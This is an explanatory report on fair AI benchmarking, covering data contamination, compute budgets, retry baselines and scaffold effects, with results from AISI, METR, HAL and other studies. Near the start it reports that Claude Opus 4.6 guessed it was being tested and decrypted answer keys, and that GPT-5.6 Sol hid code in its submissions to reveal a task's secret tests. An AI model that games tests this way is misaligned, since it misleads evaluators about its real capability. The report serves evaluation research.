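When an agent can search the web, evaluators can block sites known to hold the answers. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters, because any one of them will miss some leaks. For example, a filter that hides pages newer than the benchmark relies on the search company's dates, so pages with a wrong or missing date can get through.

Turning off search completely would remove much of what evaluators want to measure. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it.

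Benchmark authors can also encrypt their answers so that an ordinary search does not reveal them, but this may not stop a capable agent. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports 11 unintended solutions by the model on the 1,266 problems in BrowseComp. Nine involved ordinary leaks from public sources. In the other two, the model suspected that it was taking a test, tried to identify the benchmark, and found and decrypted answer files.

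Blocking web access doesn't stop a model from finding answers inside the test environment. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests.

Evaluators can look for such cases afterwards by searching the agent's logs for test questions. Han and colleagues published their complete logs so that others could do this. They also warn that published logs can spread the answers further.

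### The 2024 audit of developers

Outsiders can rarely tell how well a developer has filtered its training data unless the developer reports it. Zhang and colleagues examined what 30 developers had disclosed about train-test overlap for their flagship models, using results released before September 2024, and found that nine met their standard. A developer passed if it had published its training data, or if it gave specific overlap figures and clearly explained its method. It could also pass by filtering out test items before training, if it described the filtering well enough.

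| Disclosure | Developers |
|---|---|
| Open training data | AI2, BigCode, EleutherAI, Together AI |
| Published overlap analysis | Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI, Writer |
| Described filtering before training | Apple |
| Too little detail about the method | Google |
| No analysis | 20 others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI |

The researchers then contacted the developers that had failed. According to the paper's summary, this produced new information about three additional models, which would bring the total to 12, but a later passage includes those three in the nine.

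A developer could pass the audit even if the tests were contaminated, because the audit did not assess the quality of the developer's method. Developers with open training data passed even if nobody had searched that data for test items. OpenAI passed for GPT-4 despite its mistaken claim about the Codeforces problems.

Developers also measured overlap in different ways, so their figures were not comparable. Zhang and colleagues proposed a standard procedure with shared benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it. The researchers attributed this to a lack of incentives. A company that reports 20% overlap may look worse than one that reports nothing.

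All these models are now old, so the audit is best treated as a baseline for judging later practice.

### Recent reporting by Anthropic and OpenAI

A small sample of documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 gives some idea of current practice, but other developers may do more or less.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 names deduplication and classification among the methods used to clean the training data. Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it can reduce the number of copies of a leaked test but does not remove the last one. The card also includes Anthropic's blocklist for HLE, so readers can see which sources it covered.

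Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview went further on at least one benchmark. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic filtered test material out of the training data and used image fingerprints to find copies of test pictures. It accepted that some leaks would remain and chose a further check for each benchmark, depending on whether it could write new, equally difficult versions of the items. The recalculated SWE-bench scores came from one of these checks.

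The short section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filtering to reduce personal information but does not mention test items. OpenAI did separate training from testing in its work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test were written by another AI model, which OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This checks whether the safeguards also work against unfamiliar attacks.

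OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports the new version of ExploitBench alongside the original. Its results tables also list 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 57.2% on HLE with tools, but give no overlap figure or adjusted score for either. OpenAI had published an overlap analysis for GPT-4. New items are better evidence of what a model can do now, but readers can't use them to work out how far to discount its scores on the older tests.

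## What is a fair compute budget for comparing AI systems?

Even on an uncontaminated test, one system can beat another simply because evaluators let it use more compute. The usual remedy is a matched budget, which sets the same limit for every system. Evaluators first have to choose which unit to limit, and two systems with equal budgets in one unit often have unequal budgets in another.

### Units of budget

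Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens, produces 100 tokens a second and uses 20,000 tokens per attempt at a task. Model B costs $40 per million tokens, produces 50 a second and uses 60,000 per attempt.

| Limit for both models | What model A gets | What model B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | $10, 2.8 hours, 50 attempts | $40, 5.6 hours, 16 attempts |
| $20 | 2 million tokens, 5.6 hours, 100 attempts | 500,000 tokens, 2.8 hours, 8 attempts |
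| 1 hour | 360,000 tokens, $3.60, 18 attempts | 180,000 tokens, $7.20, 3 attempts |
| 5 attempts | 100,000 tokens, $1, 17 minutes | 300,000 tokens, $12, 1.7 hours |

Under a dollar limit, A gets four times as many tokens as B. Under a limit on attempts, it gets a third as many.

Token counts are easy to log and do not change when a company cuts its prices. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and evaluators count tokens in different ways. Some count only what the model writes, while others also count everything it reads, which can be most of the total for an agent that rereads its history at every step. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matched only reasoning tokens, and found that the token limits offered by commercial services, particularly for Gemini 2.5, did not reliably control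 how many of these tokens a model used.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, recommend that anyone choosing a product compare systems by cost in dollars, because that is what customers care about, and warn against substitutes. Mistral, for example, once advertised a model with a chart that used active parameters to represent cost. The chart made its Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama. For research on what makes models better, Kapoor and colleagues prefer compute, because prices fall over time and large companies can charge less for the same work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a proposal to measure energy per token instead, since listed prices differ more than tenfold between providers.

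Elapsed time matters to waiting users, but it depends on server speed and how much work runs in parallel. In a 2025 competition for AI agents, tasks that needed several agents took the longest although they used a moderate number of tokens, according to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026). The number of attempts is the simplest budget to state but the least informative, because an attempt can be any length.

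Training compute and tuning effort also affect the comparison, although both are used before the test begins. Researchers comparing ways of building a model can match training compute to check that a better result comes from the design and not just from more training. Tuning effort is harder to match. If a developer spends weeks adjusting its own system but runs a rival's on default settings, the comparison can still be unfair even when both systems have the same token limit.

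Tuning can also lower the cost of every later run. Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both accurate and short on HotPotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The resulting prompts cost 53% less to run than a standard optimiser's for GPT-3.5 and 41% less for Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks, but an evaluator who counts only running costs would leave the search out.

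Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Systems with different designs cannot be equal in all six, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks evaluators to declare, before they look at the results, which resources they will match, and to report the differences in the rest.

### Five tries and a checker

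A model that solves a task 40% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of at least one success in five independent tries. With a reliable checker, such as a good set of unit tests, a short program can pick out a successful try, raising the score from 40% to 92% without any improvement in the model.

Allowing up to five tries uses less than five times as much compute as a single try, on average, because the program stops at the first success. It needs a second try 60% of the time, a third 36% of the time, and so on, so the average number of tries is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.13, or about 2.3.

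Suppose a developer uses the same model to build an agent that plans, criticises and revises its work. The agent scores 85% at four times the cost of one try. The retry program is both cheaper and more accurate than the agent, so comparing the agent only with the model's 40% exaggerates the advance.

Much of the gain from making five tries depends on the checker. Without one, the program could pick the most common of its five answers. If there are only two possible answers, the correct one gets the three votes it needs 32% of the time, which is worse than a single try. If the wrong answers are all different, the correct one needs only two votes and gets them 66% of the time.

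The calculation also assumes a 40% chance of success on each task. A model can also score 40% on a benchmark by always solving 40% of the tasks and never solving the others, in which case retries add nothing. Evaluators therefore have to run the retry baseline rather than calculate it from the average score.

### Simple baselines against complex agents

Kapoor and colleagues ran such baselines in 2024 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. They compared them with three prominent agents built on language models. LDB debugs its code step by step, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes comments on why its last attempt failed. All three try out their code on the example tests in the problem description, and so did the baselines:

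- Retry: run the model up to five times at temperature zero, stopping when the code passes the example tests. This can help because the models' answers vary a little even at that setting.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the five tries to get more varied answers.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the warming baseline. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The escalation baseline was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of the three baselines on HumanEval, so nobody had shown that planning or reflection caused the agents' high scores.

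The models behind these results are long out of date, and HumanEval suits retries unusually well because its problems are short and come with tests. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and debugging might be useful on harder programming tasks.

Their way of presenting the results has lasted better. They plotted each system's accuracy against its cost and identified the accuracy-cost frontier, the set of systems that no other system, or mixture of systems, beats on both measures. If one agent scores 70% for $1 a task and another scores 90% for $5, sending half the tasks to each gives 80% for $3. An agent that scores 78% for $3 is not on the frontier, even though neither of the other two alone beats it on both measures.

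Simhadri (2026) applied this approach to tool-using agents in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*. The study kept the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) fixed and compared five ways of running it on HotPotQA, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per task.

| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
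|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.3%, 9,200 | 62.2%, 3,500 | 75.7%, 3,700 |
| One run, then a review of the answer | 39.2%, 12,400 | 63.7%, 6,000 | 85.9%, 4,800 |
| Three runs and a majority vote | 44.4%, 27,800 | 63.3%, 10,800 | 79.2%, 11,400 |
| Three runs, combined by the model | 42.8%, 35,400 | 66.7%, 15,000 | 87.7%, 13,900 |
| Up to seven runs with criticism (Reflexion) | 46.0%, 46,600 | 78.4%, 18,700 | 84.7%, 5,700 |

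On GSM8K, reviewing the answer added 10 points and used 28% more tokens. Combining three runs added 12 points but used almost four times as many tokens as a single run. On HotPotQA, where every new run repeats its searches, reviewing the answer added only one point, while a majority vote added 6 points and used three times as many tokens. The best method therefore depends on the task and the budget.

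Reflexion's results are not comparable with the others because Simhadri stopped Reflexion's retries as soon as an answer matched the known correct one. Simhadri acknowledges that this makes Reflexion's accuracy and cost look better than they would be in use. The advantage is very large on FEVER, where an agent could score 100% within three runs by trying each of the three possible labels.

### Budgets for teams of agents

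The same problem arises when several copies of a model work together. In a debate, each copy answers the question, reads the others' answers and then answers again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as the debate. Suppose five copies debate for two rounds, and the question and each answer are 500 tokens long. In the first round, each copy reads the question and writes an answer, which takes 1,000 tokens per copy and 5,000 in all. In the second, each reads the question and the other four answers and writes a new one, which takes 3,000 tokens per copy and 15,000 in all. The debate uses 20,000 tokens, as many as 20 separate answers, so testing it against a single model that gives one answer, or even five, is an unfair comparison.

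Evaluators don't always need to match budgets exactly. They can show that debate brings no benefit if a method without debate does as well using no more of the chosen resources. To show a benefit, they need debate to beat a method without it that uses at least as much of those resources as debate does.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this rule to results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate 74.7%. The debate used all the compute that the vote used, plus more for the discussion, so its apparent gain of 4.5 points over a single answer came from having five answers and not from the discussion.

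Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single model could also sample several answers. The nine studies are not a representative sample of the field, and the evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that two team methods beat repeated sampling at comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, debate by 1.3 points and another method by 2.7. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on the same test, debate was 1.5 points behind at equal tokens. Gaps this small could easily depend on the model or on how the researchers counted compute.

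Matching compute budgets exactly can be hard, as a study of web agents shows. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tested three add-ons that let an agent save lessons from earlier tasks. Because the add-ons also use tokens, the researchers gave a plain agent 15 steps per task and the agents with add-ons their usual 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent still used fewer tokens per task (74,000, compared with 83,000 to 107,000) and solved more tasks (44.8%, compared with 39.3% to 41.0%).

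Hajimiri and colleagues call the 15-step limit an approximation, because agents use different amounts on different tasks and there was no common total across the three add-ons to match. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used more tokens than two of the three agents it was compared with. It also had a filter that removed duplicate text from web pages, so the extra steps may not explain its whole lead.

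### The UK AI Security Institute's study

All these comparisons used small budgets by current standards. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study with far higher budget limits. It tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and the other with five. In total, the study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

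The researchers used the same simple scaffold for all six models on the main benchmarks. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if another model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

Each task was run five times under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the model was told after every submission whether its answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. In the second, the model was told only that its answer had been saved.

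For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The cumulative success curve shows the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 200,000, 800,000 and 3 million tokens. The curve rises to 20%, 40% and 60% at those points. An evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report 40%.

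The researchers compared scores at their own limits with scores at the limits other evaluators typically use, to see what evaluations at those usual limits miss. Where the usual limits varied, the researchers used the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain, in points | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
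| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are uncertain because their spread across models was nearly as large as their average. The FrontierMath gain is also less than one and a half tasks, since each task is worth 8.3 points. Newer models may have trained on these public problems.

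Compute may still matter on the programming benchmarks despite the small gains, because the table starts from the most generous evaluator's budget, which is already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The solutions left inside many SWE-Bench Pro containers could also have made the gains smaller, because copying a stored solution takes few tokens. HealthBench is a clearer case of compute making little difference, since all six models levelled off within the typical limit.

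In cybersecurity, most models' scores were still rising at the highest token limits. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the challenges took at least 10 million tokens to solve. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

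Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A low token limit can therefore understate progress. AISI estimated models' time horizon on its hacking challenges, meaning the length of challenge, in human working time, that they solve 80% of the time. For the best models, it was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A trend that much steeper would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

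Evaluators who fix the number of tokens still have to choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, where a run needs many tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs.

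The results come from one deliberately simple scaffold, so they are a lower bound on what extra compute can achieve. The researchers used only part of most benchmarks, and their absolute scores cannot be compared with published ones.

### Telling a model whether its answer is correct

A model that is told whether each submission is right only has to produce the right answer at some point, while a model without feedback also has to judge whether its answer is right. Each rejected answer rules out a possibility, so a model with feedback can always get a four-option multiple-choice question right by its fourth submission. McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

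On the remaining questions, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without. The corresponding gains on SWE-Bench Pro were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success, but it could still reduce the number of submissions needed. On TerminalBench, models achieved 90% of their improvement within five submissions with feedback, and needed up to 14 without it.

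Whether feedback is fair depends on whether it would be available in the situation the test represents. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked, and a mathematician can run a proof through a proof checker. But nobody can tell a model whether its answer to an unsolved expert question is correct. If a test meant to represent such questions gives feedback, the score measures how well the model searches when someone already knows the answer.

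The condition without feedback also differs slightly from what a user would experience, because McFadyen and colleagues gave full credit if any submission in the run was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, while success rates on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall.

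### One budget, the best budget or a whole curve

Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens and 55% with 10 million, while model B solves 40% and 65%. A leads by 10 points at the smaller budget but trails by 10 at the larger one, so an evaluator who publishes only one comparison determines which model looks better by choosing the budget.

A common budget still makes sense for a customer who knows how much they can spend. It works less well as a general measure of ability, because a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This pattern is based on software and hacking tasks, and there is a lot of variation around it.

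Letting each system use its own best budget avoids penalising a model that works slowly but well. It suits safety tests, which look for the most a model can do. But evaluators have to search for the best budget, and reporting the best result from that search inflates the score. If performance is still rising at the largest budget they can test, they have found only a lower bound on what the system can do. A system can also win by using more compute, which matched budgets are meant to prevent.

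A full curve of score against budget serves both purposes and requires only one set of long runs, because recording when each run succeeded gives the score at every smaller budget. The long runs are still expensive. Five runs on each of 100 tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, could use 5 billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an average price of $2 per million. With a limit of 1 million, they would cost at most $1,000.

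Scores for small budgets may also be too low if they are read off a long run. A model told it has only 100,000 tokens might skip some checks and answer sooner than one told it has 10 million. Evaluators can test this by rerunning a few tasks under the small limit.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting curves of performance against budget and comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range. This seems the best general rule, provided that evaluators who also want a headline number specify its budget in advance. AISI is trying to reduce the expense by forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", based on the point at which more compute stops helping a model solve new tasks.

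### Comparing AI systems with people

Human work isn't measured in tokens, so a comparison with people has to use time or money. RE-Bench (METR, 2024) gave AI agents and human experts equal time on machine learning research engineering tasks. Here too the winner depended on the limit, with agents doing better when time was short and experts when it was long.

Equal time limits can allow very unequal spending. When METR later let agents run several experiments at once instead of waiting for each to finish, the agents spent money on inference about twice as fast. A person's working day can't be reconfigured in this way.

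In July 2026, METR proposed comparing people and agents by cost instead. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and human experts would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

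METR interviewed two leading contestants and used a language model to estimate the work behind other entries. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then ran six models for up to five days each, with up to $10,000 for inference and experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3%. GPT-5.5 followed with $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 initially seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

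The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption tenfold changes the result for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and assuming the lowest cost reverses the order of the two models.

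METR also counted costs differently for the agents and the contestants. The agents' costs included computing time for experiments, which made up about 70–90% of the total in most runs. METR left these costs out for the contestants, who reported spending only $3,000 to $4,000 each on all their entries. It also left out the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contestant put at around 500 hours over a year. The horizon is shorter as a result, because leaving out those hours made the contestants look cheaper than they were, while the agents' inefficient use of experiments made the agents look more expensive.

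The method also works only if people eventually overtake the agent as the budget grows. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, and models newer than these may come closer to that on some problems.

### How often do papers and developers state their budgets?

The best evidence on developers comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who looked up the limits that other evaluators had used on the seven benchmarks. Their 61 sources were mostly developers' announcements and system cards, benchmark papers and leaderboards. Many left out basic information:

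| Limit | Share of sources that did not state it |
|---|---|
| Turns per run | 93% |
| Cost | 93% |
| Time | 77% |
| Tokens | 69% |
| Runs per task | 56% |
| Submissions per run | 46% |

Reporting was worse than average for SWE-Bench Pro. Of the 20 sources listed for it, one stated a token limit and two stated a limit on turns. Some evaluators may have reported no cost limit because they set none, but a reader cannot tell these cases from undisclosed limits. The count covers only sources the researchers chose for these seven benchmarks, not AI evaluations in general.

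Evidence on academic papers is more limited. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) checked eight papers that introduced well-known agent benchmarks. None reported how much inference its experiments used, whether in tokens, dollars or time. One person did all the scoring, using only the abstract and the project's web page for two of the papers. The papers also predate much current practice, and later users of the same benchmarks may report more.

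Stating a budget is easier than matching it, and none of these audits measures how often published comparisons use matched budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's nine studies show how much the choice of baseline can matter, but they were not sampled to estimate that rate. No figure exists for the tables in which developers compare their new models with their rivals'.

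## How much of a score comes from the scaffold?

Two agents with the same model and budget can get different scores because the scaffold controls what the model reads, which tools it has and when it stops. A scaffold, which some developers call a harness, consists of instructions, tools, memory, a turn limit, retry rules and a stopping rule.

### What each part can change

In ReAct, a common and simple scaffold, the model reasons about the task and chooses a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the history, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

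Instructions that sound sensible can still lower a score. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are told not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that this instruction made some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, withhold answers even when they had found the right information. Agents are also supposed to return a blank answer if they find nothing, but the scaffold's instructions called for an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

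Extra tools don't always help. On SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort scored 9.2% with a plain prompt and 4.6% in a scaffold that gave it tools such as Python and a Wikipedia search. The difference is only three problems, so it may be due to chance. The cost rose from $1.74 to $46.30.

How the scaffold handles memory can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose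 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

Turn limits and stopping rules determine which unfinished runs count as failures. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, running out of turns was a typical failure in the OpenHands-SDK scaffold, while agents in the OpenCode scaffold tended to idle until their time ran out. Both patterns appeared with each of the study's two models, which suggests that the scaffolds caused them.

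A retry rule should distinguish crashes from wrong answers. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) repeated runs that had crashed or never started, but not runs that ended in a wrong answer. If those runs had also been repeated, the score would have measured success over several tries instead of one.

Safeguards can also change a score. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but when a safety classifier triggers, Fable 5 passes the task to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A table by R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% and Fable 5 at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

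Even a scaffold's name doesn't fully identify it, because products change quickly. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that ran one model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding scaffold. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

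Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans the next steps, carries them out with tools, and then accepts the answer or sends it back for more work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

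Starace ran each combination three times on the same 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, using the official scorer. The hypotheses and design were registered on OSF. The registered plan had extended reasoning switched on, but Starace turned it off for every model because pilot runs showed unpredictable costs, and disclosed the change.

These are the Level 2 results:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst (95% interval) |
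|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 points (12 to 29) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 points (2 to 20) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 points (7 to 22) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points (10 to 24) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points (2 to 13) |

The intervals in the last column make the gaps look more certain than they are. The best score minus the worst can never be negative, so chance alone produces a gap above zero. For GPT-5.5, no difference between any two scaffolds was statistically significant.

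Starace's headline figure, 28 points for Opus 4.7, is larger than any in the table. A software fault ended many of the Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds but none in ReAct. The table counts those runs as failures, while the 28-point figure excludes them, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. They may have been harder, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed web pages from a long history. The fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs. If half of those would otherwise have succeeded, the gap between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater would be about 22 points.

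ReAct also ran with a web browser instead of a search tool and without a text editor, although the plan specified the same tools for every scaffold. The gap between ReAct and the other scaffolds therefore reflects differences in both their tools and how they organise the work.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they give the cleanest comparison. Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor (95% interval 12 to 29), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor (4 to 19). The other three models showed no clear difference.

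The scaffold can also change how models rank. GPT-5.5 was 7 points ahead of Gemini in ReAct and 4 points behind it in planner-then-executor. Each score has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so either lead could be due to chance. Still, an evaluator who ran only one scaffold would have published only one of these rankings.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but rejected the prediction because Opus had the largest gap at Level 2. That result depends on leaving out the runs lost to the fault. If those runs count as failures, Haiku, the weakest model, has the largest gap at both levels.

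Longer output does not explain why the planning scaffolds did better. At Level 2, planner-then-executor averaged about 6 tool calls and 2,900 output tokens per attempt, while ReAct averaged 22 calls and 4,800 tokens.

### Evidence of smaller effects

Some coding studies have found little difference between scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's default scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the data. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

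*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the same model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Starace also cites work by Ndzomga covering 33 scaffolds, in which agents' rankings stayed stable but their exact scores became harder to predict.

These results are compatible with the large effects on ARC-AGI-3, where the official scaffold lacked something the model normally relies on. Among scaffolds that supply suitable tools and memory, the choice probably affects cost more than accuracy, at least for strong models on coding tasks.

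### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to run many models and scaffolds with the same evaluation software. Their study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. It cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run.

They also checked how earlier evaluators had tested the same models. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the listed models in the same scaffold. The count refers to these lists:

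- Models: Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with and without high reasoning; o4-mini at low and high effort; o3 and GPT-5 at medium effort; GPT-4.1; DeepSeek R1; DeepSeek V3; and Gemini 2.0 Flash.
- Benchmarks: AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard, GAIA, Online Mind2Web, SciCode, ScienceAgentBench, SWE-bench Verified Mini, TAU-bench Airline and USACO.

The two benchmarks appear to be GAIA and SWE-bench, judging by the paper's list of earlier results. The list has no separate results for CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench because they already used HAL as their official leaderboard. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and practice may have changed since.

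HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, show why a shared scaffold matters and why one may not be enough:

| Model | SeeAct scaffold | Browser-Use scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

GPT-5 was about 6 points ahead in SeeAct and 8 points behind in Browser-Use. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on such a difference is about 8 points, so the lead in SeeAct could be due to chance. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 36.3% in Browser-Use and 30.3% in SeeAct.

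They also compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a generalist scaffold that works on several. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

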